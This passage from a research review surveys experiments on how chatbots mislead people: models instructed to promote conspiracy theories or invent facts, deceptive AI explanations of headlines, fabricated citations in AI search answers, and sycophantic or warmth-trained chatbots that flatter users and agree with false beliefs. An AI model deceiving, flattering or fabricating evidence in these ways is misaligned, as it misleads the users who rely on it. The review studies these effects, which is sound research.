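After debunking, the share of people who would probably post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. The chatbots that promoted the theory had much less influence: the share who would post in favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and about 4 with Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theory, the share who would post in favour fell by 20.8 points.

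The apparent size of the truth advantage depends heavily on GPT-5.2. Across all conversations, debunking changed posts 28 times as much as promotion did. Among conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, the ratio was still roughly three to one. The advantage appeared even among people whose private belief had not moved toward the chatbot's position. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. For ethical reasons, nobody posted anything, so the result concerns what people said they would do.

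### Correcting the false beliefs

Everyone who had talked with a chatbot that promoted a conspiracy theory received a correction before leaving the study. They first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, then had a second conversation in which GPT-4o went through the earlier transcript and rebutted each false claim.

In the first experiment, belief fell 19.2 points from its level after the conversation promoting the conspiracy theory and ended 5.8 points below where it started. In the second, it fell 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below where it started. The participant who had become 99% sure about chemtrails ended at 10%.

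In the fourth experiment, participants who had talked with a debunking chatbot also received the correction, and the effect of the debunking persisted. People were therefore not simply turning against whatever the first chatbot had told them. But participants gave their final rating only after both the written notice and the second conversation, so the experiments cannot separate the effects of the two.

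The correction was also far more thorough than an ordinary user is likely to get. It came within minutes, from researchers who knew what had happened, and the correcting model could read the instructions given to the chatbot that had promoted the conspiracy theory. The experiments did not follow up with participants. The effect of the correction might fade within weeks, as the effect of a distrusted source did in Hovland and Weiss's experiment, though a detailed rebuttal gives people more to remember than a simple warning about the source.

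### Trust before and after the conversation

Participants trusted AI more after talking with either chatbot. In the first experiment, trust rose by 0.52 points on the seven-point scale when the chatbot promoted a conspiracy theory (0.51 in the January version) and by 0.37 when it debunked one. The difference between the two randomly assigned groups, 0.15 points, is small, and in the second experiment a difference of similar standardised size fell just short of statistical significance. Participants gave these ratings before the correction, when they did not yet know that the chatbot had misled them. The increase shows that a deceptive conversation need not reduce users' trust in a chatbot while the deception goes unnoticed.

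People's existing trust in AI also mattered, according to the July version. Costello and colleagues pooled the four experiments and used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches many personal characteristics for those that predict a larger effect. They measured the effect as the gap between the belief changes expected from promotion and from debunking. This gap was 5.4 points wider for each standard deviation increase in baseline trust in AI, and 4.2 points narrower for more frequent AI users. It averaged 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable quarter. Political views did not reliably predict the gap.

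The January version, with only three experiments, found no consistent link between baseline trust and belief change. The later result is a correlation from an exploratory analysis of a larger and more varied sample, and it may not hold up. If it does, it looks more like acceptance bias than poor discrimination, because people who trusted AI more moved further in both directions and so were easier to inform as well as to mislead.

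### Did feeling informed change people's minds?

Participants in the first experiment rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories more highly on most measures than the one that debunked them. They gave it 6.15 out of 10 for information they had not heard before, compared with 5.14 for the debunking chatbot. They rated the strength of its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84. On a scale from −2 (adversarial) to 2 (collaborative), they rated it 0.83 (0.82 in the January version), compared with 0.41. They saw almost no difference in bias between the two. The second experiment produced the same pattern.

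The July version is inconsistent about the combined results of the four experiments. According to the abstract, chatbots that promoted conspiracy theories were rated more informative and collaborative than those that debunked them, but one sentence on the pooled results gives the debunking chatbots the higher overall rating, by 0.23 standard deviations. That sentence may have the two conditions reversed, since the separate results for the first two experiments match the abstract.

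Participants rated the promoting chatbot after the conversation, and after they had reported their new belief. Those it had convinced might have called its arguments strong and its information new because they were convinced, so these ratings don't show that it persuaded people by making them feel informed.

The belief changes don't fit the inference well either. If feeling informed changed people's minds, the chatbot with the better ratings should have changed them more, but in the first two experiments it did not. Feeling informed could still have had an effect if the debunking chatbot had another advantage of about the same size, perhaps from being right, but these experiments can't separate the two.

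The chatbots also differed in ways other than how informative they seemed. The promoting chatbot supported a suspicion participants already had, which may have raised its other ratings as well as its collaborativeness rating. Its arguments were probably also newer to participants, since most people have heard the official account of the moon landing and far fewer have heard a detailed case against it.

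Costello and colleagues suspect that chatbots persuade mainly by making many factual-sounding claims, but none of their four experiments varied the number of claims. To test whether information itself persuades, an experiment would have to vary how much information the chatbot gives while keeping it on the same side of the argument.

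## Experiments on answers that look more informative

Hackenburg and colleagues came close to such a test. They told chatbots to argue for political positions in different ways, including by supplying many facts, and counted the claims made under each instruction. Their three studies ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and covered 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The positions were mostly opinions about policy, so a participant who came to agree with one had not necessarily been misled, although the chatbot's supporting claims could be false.

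### Adding claims

The researchers randomly gave the chatbot one of eight instructions. The simplest was to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, to appeal to the user's moral values or to draw out the user's views before arguing. The instruction to present plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the simplest. Moral appeals and drawing out the user's views did worse than the simplest instruction.

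Chatbots made more checkable claims when they were told to use facts. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation under that instruction and fewer than 10 under the others. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the model, its training and whether it had information about the user. They estimated that the average number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion between all these conditions, and for 75% among models that AI companies had trained for public use. These percentages describe differences between versions of the chatbot, not why one person changes their mind and another doesn't.

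The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so the instruction to use facts must have caused the extra persuasion. It is less certain that the number of claims caused it, because a chatbot told to use evidence may also write longer messages, sound more expert or spend less time on stories, and the researchers did not hold those features constant. The correlation between claims and persuasion is also imprecise because it is based on only eight instructions (0.76, 95% interval 0.05 to 0.99).

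### What happened to accuracy

The changes that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An automated fact-checker rated 62% of claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o as accurate when the chatbot was instructed to use facts, compared with 78% without that instruction. The chatbot also made far more claims when told to use facts, so a user would see roughly nine or more inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about two. The number of accurate claims also rose, from fewer than 8 to more than 15.

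Training had a similar effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. In the conditions that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, chatbots made an average of 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions.

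Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the false claims themselves persuaded people or were a by-product of making so many claims. They told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. It was 0.7 points less persuasive than when told simply to use information, a difference that could be due to chance. But this is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

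A second analysis compared conditions with the same total number of claims and found that those with more inaccurate claims were not reliably more persuasive. Replacing true claims with false ones therefore does not seem to have helped the chatbot persuade people. This fits the experiments on conspiracy theories, in which a chatbot's most accurate conversations raised belief about as much as its average ones. Being allowed to invent facts may help a deceptive chatbot mainly when it would otherwise run out of true ones.

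### Adding an explanation

A more direct test of whether added information misleads people is to give everyone the same wrong answer but include an explanation for only some of them. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) did this with news headlines in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. Each of 589 Americans rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received feedback from an AI system and could then revise the rating. One randomly chosen group saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", while the other saw the label followed by a reason.

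Within each group, about half of the labels were honest and half were deceptive. The researchers had GPT-3, a model from 2020, generate the reasons by completing the sentences "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because". One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, a US provider of reproductive health care, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), quotes the honest explanation, which was that the organisation had said nothing about such an event. The deceptive explanation described a nationwide bus tour that would stop in Raleigh. Honest and deceptive explanations did not differ significantly in length, reading level or emotional tone.

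The coefficients that Danry and colleagues report imply these average ratings after the feedback:

| Headline | Honest label | Deceptive label | Honest label and explanation | Deceptive label and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 1.68 | 2.39 | 1.61 | 2.64 |
| True | 3.62 | 2.61 | 3.77 | 2.36 |

Without an explanation, a deceptive label raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points compared with an honest one. Adding explanations widened the difference by another 0.32 points. For true headlines, the deceptive label lowered belief by 1.01 points, and adding explanations lowered it by a further 0.40. These two figures are calculated from the paper's coefficients of −1.72 and −0.72, which measure how far the effects on true headlines differ from those on false ones.

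Deceptive labels caused most of the harm. With honest labels alone, people rated true headlines almost two points above false ones, but with deceptive labels alone they rated the two kinds almost equally. When deceptive explanations were added, people believed false headlines slightly more than true ones. Honest explanations also made honest labels a little more effective, so explanations made feedback more convincing whether it was honest or deceptive.

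Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, because people revised their ratings more after reading them, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. (An appendix table gives the same two figures but labels them as results for headlines and trivia.) The researchers suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. But participants could often judge a headline correctly before they saw any feedback, which left them more room to move away from the truth than toward it. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, which recruited only undecided people, GPT-4o had no clear advantage when arguing for the conspiracy theory, so the apparent advantage of deceptive explanations may partly reflect people's initial beliefs.

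Deceptive explanations misled people less when their reasoning was logically invalid. Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was correct. One invalid explanation in their materials supported a headline about the news channel Newsmax planning to expand. It stated that the channel backed Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager, but both statements could be true even if Newsmax had no plans to expand.

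Deceptive feedback raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less when the explanation was logically invalid. The regression implies an increase of about 0.57 points for invalid explanations, compared with 0.92 for valid ones, although the paper's discussion says that invalid explanations had no effect on belief in false headlines. For true headlines, the researchers found no significant difference between valid and invalid explanations. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations concerned different headlines, some of which may have been easier to believe.

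Explanations made no significant difference for another 610 people who judged trivia. A deceptive label alone raised belief in false trivia statements by 1.19 points, more than a label and an explanation together raised belief in false headlines. People may have had so little basis for judging the trivia that they accepted the label without needing a reason. The materials may also have been flawed. The earlier version of the paper gives the statement that the black box in a plane is black as an example of a true statement, and says the deceptive explanation was that the box is painted bright orange. Flight recorders are in fact orange, so at least one "deceptive" explanation was correct.

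Other participant characteristics offered little protection. People who scored higher on a test of resisting quick, intuitive answers were not significantly less affected by deceptive feedback. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were somewhat more likely to believe a false headline when it came with a deceptive explanation. However, they rated their knowledge only after seeing the feedback, which may have made them feel better informed.

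### Making the answer longer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the length of explanations for the same answers. They showed 179 people multiple-choice or trivia questions with a language model's answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The shortest version gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. Short explanations had a median of 24 or 34 words, depending on the model, and long ones between 64 and 115.

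People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with none, and more confident still when the explanation was long. But they became no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The researchers measured this with the AUC, the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for no explanation, with moderate statistical evidence that there was no real difference between the two. Both scores are poor, equivalent to a d′ of about 0.14 and 0.25 if the ratings are normally distributed.

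Length therefore worked like acceptance bias, as the elaboration likelihood model predicts when people cannot judge the arguments themselves. Steyvers and colleagues had chosen questions they expected most participants to find hard. On the multiple-choice questions, people who could see GPT-3.5's answer got 51% right, and the model got 52%. A physicist might have found an error in a long explanation of a collision between two carts, but few of these participants could.

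People were also much less confident in an answer when the model wrote "I am not sure" than when it wrote "I am sure", at every length of explanation. Longer explanations raised confidence on average, even though those for uncertain answers could include reasons for doubt.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports an experiment in which people judged whether claims were true. Without help, they had little confidence. When they received retrieved passages, a model's explanation or both, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they were wrong. Seeing the source passages did not prevent overconfidence, and people were more confident with the passages than with an explanation alone.

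Neither experiment separates length from the number of claims. A long explanation usually contains more claims as well as more words. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare a padded answer with a concise one that makes the same claims.

### Adding links

A link can make an answer look well supported without adding anything to its text. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this in spring 2024 with 4,927 US adults. Participants read answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Some participants saw an answer with clickable references, and others the same answer without them.

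Participants rated whether each answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy, and Li and Aral combined the five ratings into a trust score. The score measures trust in a particular answer, which may differ from general trust in AI. References raised the score and made people more willing to share the answer with a friend. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) also found that citations increased trust in a chatbot's answers.

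In Li and Aral's experiment, broken, irrelevant or invented references raised trust as much as valid ones, an effect they describe as a "veneer of rigor". But the two versions of the answers differed only slightly. For seven of the questions, the researchers replaced just one reference with a bad one. They left the answers to the other two unchanged because Google's own answers already contained invented references. Someone who didn't click the bad link would usually have had no way to notice that it was bad.

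The text of the answer also stayed the same in every condition. The experiment shows that people trust an answer more when it has references, even if one of them is bad. It does not show that references make people believe false statements, because it didn't compare false answers with and without references. References significantly raised trust for three of the nine questions, which were about inflation policy, civilian oversight of police and jobs replaced by AI.

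Participants who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the answers than those who did not, so the references prompted some people to look further. Among all participants who read AI answers, those who reported more trust clicked more but spent less time on each answer. Li and Aral suggest that trust makes people less critical, but this finding is a correlation, and people who find an answer clear might both trust it more and read it faster.

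Two other additions did not raise trust. One group read an explanation of how Google's AI search works, including its strengths and weaknesses, and on average trusted the answers no more than people who had not read it. The explanations in Danry and colleagues' study gave reasons for believing a particular claim, so the two findings don't conflict. Another group saw statements highlighted in green if they matched other web pages and in orange if they conflicted with them or had no match. Highlighting lowered trust even when it included green, perhaps because any orange reminded people that the answer could be wrong.

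These results matter for a large audience. Li and Aral found that AI Overviews were available in seven countries in late 2024. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) reports that AI Overviews had reached 229 countries by 2025.

### Presenting it as a chat

The format of an answer can also make people more or less likely to notice errors. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this in two experiments with 1,222 people. Everyone received the same information on several general-knowledge topics. Some watched it appear as if ChatGPT were typing it, some heard it from a voice assistant such as Alexa, and others read it as an encyclopedia entry. The researchers had inserted factual errors or contradictions into the information on half of the topics.

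People rated accurate passages as more credible than inaccurate ones in every format, but the size of the gap varied. In both experiments, people who heard the information were worse at telling accurate passages from inaccurate ones than people who read the encyclopedia entry. The evidence on typed chat is weaker, because people who watched the typed answer did significantly worse than encyclopedia readers only in the second experiment. Using real brand names or neutral mock-ups made no difference in that experiment, so Wikipedia's reputation does not seem to explain the result.

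A later pair of German experiments used entirely correct information. In February 2024, 1,059 adults read about nanoparticles in sunscreen, either as a chat that unfolded gradually or as a static page with headings. Half were told the source was an AI chatbot and half that it was a human scientist. People who saw the unfolding chat considered the source more objective and trustworthy and the information more credible, whichever source they were told it came from. They also trusted the scientist more than the chatbot, with average ratings of 5.64 and 5.11 out of 7.

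The German researchers had expected a conversational format to make the source seem less objective, but it made the source seem more objective. Their credibility result is consistent with Anderl and colleagues' finding that conversational formats are more believable. But the sunscreen information was correct, so participants weren't wrong to believe it more readily. Only Anderl and colleagues' study can show whether the format makes people worse at detecting falsehoods, because half of its passages contained errors.

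The same German team had tested a disclaimer in October 2023. They showed 508 adults a chat about nanoparticles in sunscreen and told half of them beforehand that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its answers might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. It slightly lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity, but by less than the minimum the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful effect. More than half of the participants failed a memory check on what they had been told about the data sources, but excluding them did not change the results. Unlike this general disclaimer, Li and Aral's highlighting marked particular statements, and it did lower trust.

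In all of these experiments on format, people only watched, listened or read. Hackenburg and colleagues let people talk to the chatbot and found a much larger advantage for conversation. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A conversation also lasts longer and lets the chatbot answer objections, so this advantage reflects both the format and the additional, better-targeted content. Anderl and colleagues tested the appearance of a chat alone, using a typing animation, and found small effects.

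### Whether users felt informed

Most of these researchers changed the answer without asking people how informative they found it. Danry and colleagues measured belief, and Steyvers and colleagues measured confidence. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate the conversation, but their analysis of information relies on claims counted from the transcripts. Their results therefore concern information density and do not show whether users felt better informed when they received 25 claims instead of 10.

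Li and Aral came closer to measuring perceived informativeness by asking whether an answer was complete, but they averaged this rating with ratings of accuracy and trustworthiness. A reference could have raised the average without making anyone feel that they had learned more. The German team measured perceived objectivity, which correlated so strongly with credibility that participants may hardly have distinguished the two.

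Anderl and colleagues did measure some reactions that might link the format to belief. In the first experiment, people felt more as though they were interacting with an intelligent being when they watched the typed chat (3.72 out of 7) than when they read the encyclopedia entry (2.49). They found the two about equally easy to follow. Ease of understanding, enjoyment and the sense of interacting with an intelligent being all predicted how credible people found the information. But participants gave these ratings after judging every passage, so belief may have shaped the ratings, as it may have with those of the conspiracy-promoting chatbot.

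Costello and colleagues asked how much new information the chatbot had provided but did not vary the amount. An experiment that did both could compare a list of familiar facts with a single invented document. The list should have the larger effect if the number of claims is what persuades people, and the document should if the feeling of learning something new matters more.

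## Experiments on warm, agreeable and flattering chatbots

People may also believe a chatbot because it seems to be on their side. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, participants found the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories more collaborative than the one that debunked them. The researchers only measured this impression, but others have tried to change it by making chatbots friendlier or more agreeable.

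Friendliness is about a chatbot's tone rather than whether it agrees with the user, so a chatbot can kindly tell someone they are wrong or coldly tell them they are right. If a warm tone makes people easier to mislead, a warm chatbot should be more believable even when it contradicts the user. If agreement makes people easier to mislead, an agreeable chatbot will mainly strengthen false beliefs they already hold, and will have no special advantage in giving them new ones. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean excessive agreement, flattery or validation, so the term often covers both friendliness and agreement.

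### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum, where members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the poster's behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

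The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the endorsing version than with the critical one. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends | Quality of the reply | Trust in its competence | Trust in its integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.61 |
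| Imagined dispute, labelled human or AI | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.68 | +0.68 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.43 | +0.45 |

Endorsement made people surer that they were right and more trusting of the adviser. After a critical reply, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault in messages to the other person in the dispute, compared with 50% after an endorsing reply. Cheng and colleagues found that, across 11 ordinary chatbot models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

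The experiments had no neutral version because participants often read neutral replies as approval. The trust ratings therefore can't show whether agreement raised trust or criticism lowered it. In the live chat, nobody independently judged who was at fault, and the critical chatbot was told to disapprove of whatever the participant had done. The result shows that the chatbot's stance influenced people, but either version could have been the one that misled them.

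The first experiment separated tone from agreement. GPT-4o rewrote each reply in the voice of a close friend while keeping its content, according to the 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. The warmer wording had no significant effect on whether people felt they were in the right or wanted to make amends. It may have softened criticism a little, since the preprint's coefficients suggest that warmth raised trust in the adviser's integrity by about 0.4 points when the adviser was critical, but not when it was endorsing.

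The second experiment is a useful test of whether trust makes people easier to influence. Participants read identical replies, but the researchers told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed human more, by 0.56 points for competence and 1.09 for integrity, but the label did not significantly affect how they judged the dispute. Hovland and Weiss's work on source credibility would lead us to expect an effect. However, the label changed other things besides trust, and comparing a person with an AI may not show what happens when people trust one chatbot more than another.

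Participants who considered the adviser more objective were influenced more by its endorsement. But they rated its objectivity only after reading the reply, so being convinced may have led them to rate it higher.

### Conversations about politics

Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the design of the three experiments in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje, Ye and colleagues. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o. The chatbot validated one group's views on gun control, questioned another group's views, and had no special instructions for a third group. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment had 1,019 participants and used GPT-5 to discuss abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

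Agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones did the reverse. People seem poor at noticing bias in their own favour. They preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased, but considered the disagreeable ones highly biased. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that participants' written comments mentioned objectivity about as often after endorsement as after criticism.

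In the third experiment, with 1,183 people, Rathje and colleagues divided the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots into versions that supplied facts and versions that only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on how extreme and certain people's attitudes were, while validation accounted for their enjoyment of the conversation. The result for facts is consistent with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that chatbots persuade best when told to supply facts and evidence.

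A chatbot's tendency to agree can also affect which facts a user hears. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that evidence chosen to confirm a person's belief can make them more certain without bringing them closer to the truth. Suppose someone thinks school uniforms improve grades, and a chatbot lists only schools where grades rose after uniforms were introduced. Every example may be true, but the user learns nothing about the schools where grades fell. An agreeable chatbot could mislead users this way without any instruction to deceive.

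The two experiments on politics described here dealt with questions that have no correct answer, so a more extreme attitude to gun control doesn't count as a false belief. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) also measured the model's accuracy, but in a separate test. It compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy before agreement, one told to be gently agreeable, one told to be strongly agreeable, and one given no special instructions. Two hundred people discussed three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. In the accuracy test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions.

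| Version | Correct after repeated challenges | Participants' opinion changed | Opinion moved away from neutral | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Gently agreeable | 44.7% | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

The last three columns give percentages of discussions. Participants trusted the accuracy-first version less than the one without special instructions (3.73 against 4.26 out of 5) and found it the least respectful of the four versions. The versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's opinions, but with about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Opinions became stronger less often with the accuracy-first version.

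Making the chatbot more agreeable than usual did not significantly improve its ratings. The version without special instructions already sided with users on 72% to 80% of questions in tests where 50% would be neutral, so there may have been little to gain from more agreement. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed tone and agreement together. The accuracy-first version's lower ratings could therefore reflect its disagreement, its tone, or both.

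In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people talked with a chatbot that reinforced their view, opposed it or gave a balanced account. Average trust was 5.17 for the reinforcing chatbot, 4.56 for the opposing one and 5.49 for the balanced one. Because people trusted the reinforcing chatbot no more than the balanced one, at least some of the trust gap between agreeing and disagreeing chatbots in other experiments may arise because disagreement lowers trust. Two participants complained that the opposing chatbot changed its opinions, which could also have lowered trust in it.

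### Training models to be warmer

Making a chatbot warm can also change what it says. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations with more empathy and informality while preserving their meaning and accuracy. They then trained five models on the rewritten responses and compared each with its original version on questions with verifiable answers.

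Warmth training increased the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The paper's abstract gives larger increases, of 10 to 30 points.

The models did worse when users stated a false belief, for instance by asking for the capital of France and adding that they thought it was London. The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion. In the paper's illustration, a user who is feeling down suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

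To test whether any retraining would raise error rates as much, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. Warm models also gave shorter answers, but after adjusting for length, their error rates were still 6.99 points higher. Most of the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable.

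These error rates describe only the models' answers, since no participant read a false answer and decided whether to believe it. A less accurate chatbot can still mislead people more often without any change in their judgement. Suppose a user accepts 70% of false answers from any chatbot. If a chatbot gives 20 false answers in 100, the user accepts 14 of them. If warmth training raises the number of false answers to 27, the user accepts about 19, with the same discrimination and acceptance bias.

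### Does a warm tone make a false claim more believable?

An experiment to isolate tone would give everyone the same false claim and the same supporting arguments, in either warm or neutral wording. Cheng and colleagues' rewritten replies come closest, and the warmer wording did not affect participants' judgements. But participants read only one reply, and it concerned who had behaved badly rather than a fact they could look up.

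Other evidence suggests that tone matters. In *The Decision to Verify*, people searching for information agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm than when it was neutral. *Personalized to Persuade* describes earlier research in which warmth nudged people toward accepting an AI's answer when they were very uncertain. Uncertainty could explain the different results. Someone reading about a family argument usually has a view of who was at fault, but someone asking an obscure factual question may have little to go on except the chatbot's manner. The elaboration likelihood model predicts this pattern, and researchers could test this explanation by varying both tone and question difficulty.

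Fixed text matters in such a test because instructing a chatbot to be warm can change what it says as well as its tone. When Ibrahim and colleagues gave three models that instruction without retraining them, accuracy sometimes fell, though less consistently than with retraining. If users accept more errors from a live chatbot that has been told to be warm, researchers need to check that it has not also started to agree more or use different arguments. Rathje and colleagues' third experiment separated facts from validation, but it did not compare warm and neutral versions of the same argument.

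The evidence that people are more susceptible to a chatbot that seems collaborative is therefore weak when the impression comes from its tone and stronger when it comes from agreement. Even with agreement, much of the effect seems to come from which facts the chatbot selects. The experiments also mostly reinforced views people already held, whereas Costello and colleagues' debunking chatbots were about as effective at changing people's minds as the promoting ones, despite seeming less collaborative.

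### A friendly chatbot that corrects its own mistake

A user's bond with a chatbot might help it mislead them, but could also help it correct the mistake. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people talked for about 15 minutes with Drew, a sociable chatbot that asked about their day and shared its favourite food. Drew then made a false health claim, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. After more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry or from a webpage.

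All three corrections worked about equally well. On a seven-point scale, belief in the false claim fell by 2.79 points when Drew corrected itself, 3.00 when Dr. Kerry corrected Drew and 2.61 when the webpage did. Participants rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 after it corrected itself, compared with 4.79 after Dr. Kerry's correction and 4.76 after the webpage's. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoided damage to Drew's credibility. But they measured credibility only at the end, so Drew may still have lost some trust when it corrected itself.

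People who felt they had disclosed more about themselves changed their belief more when Drew corrected itself (a correlation of 0.38). The correlation was close to zero when the correction came from the webpage (−0.02) and slightly negative when it came from Dr. Kerry (−0.12). Self-disclosure and social attraction (how much people liked Drew's company) both predicted belief change in a regression that included other measures of the relationship, but again only when Drew corrected itself.

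This evidence is thin. The reported statistics imply an analysis of 102 people, with 33 in the self-correction group, 33 in the expert group and 36 in the webpage group. The correlation for self-disclosure was significantly stronger with self-correction than with the expert (p = 0.045), but the same test against the webpage is not significant (p of about 0.09). Sen and Lee also report that four measures of the relationship explained 82.5% of the variance in belief change after self-correction. That figure matches a regression without an intercept, in which the average fall in belief alone would account for about three-quarters.

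The researchers also didn't assign people to form stronger or weaker bonds, so participants who opened up to Drew may simply have been more engaged. Participants rated the relationship after the correction, which could have affected their ratings. Everyone met the same friendly chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether friendliness made the spinach claim more believable.

Some participants were suspicious of Drew's friendliness in hindsight when the correction came from another source. One thought Drew had seemed credible "probably because he was so pleasant", and another suspected that the friendliness had hidden a wish to lie. A bond with a chatbot may therefore make people more receptive when it admits an error, but this doesn't help them if a deceptive chatbot never admits one.

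Fifteen minutes is also a short time to form a bond. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 people, including a three-week experiment, and found that sycophantic AI changed how users approached their closest relationships. They studied those relationships, so it remains open whether weeks with an agreeable chatbot would make people more likely to believe its false claims.

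## Whether people who trust AI more are easier to mislead

The same answer can mislead one person and not another, possibly because some people trust AI more. In several studies, people who report more trust accept more of an AI system's mistakes, though the link is much stronger in some than in others. Few researchers have tried to change people's trust and then checked whether they relied less on false information.

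### Puzzles with a chatbot that was secretly right or wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found one of the strongest links between trusting AI and being misled by it. They ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people, who gave 9,593 answers to puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind easily. In the best-known item of the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

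In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone, and another 238 could open a chatbot based on GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. Participants could ignore the chatbot or reject its answer, and they typed in the final answers themselves.

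People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People who could use a chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct, a gain of 25 points, and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, a loss of 14 points (15 in the abstract). They opened the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was correct and 79.8% if it was wrong.

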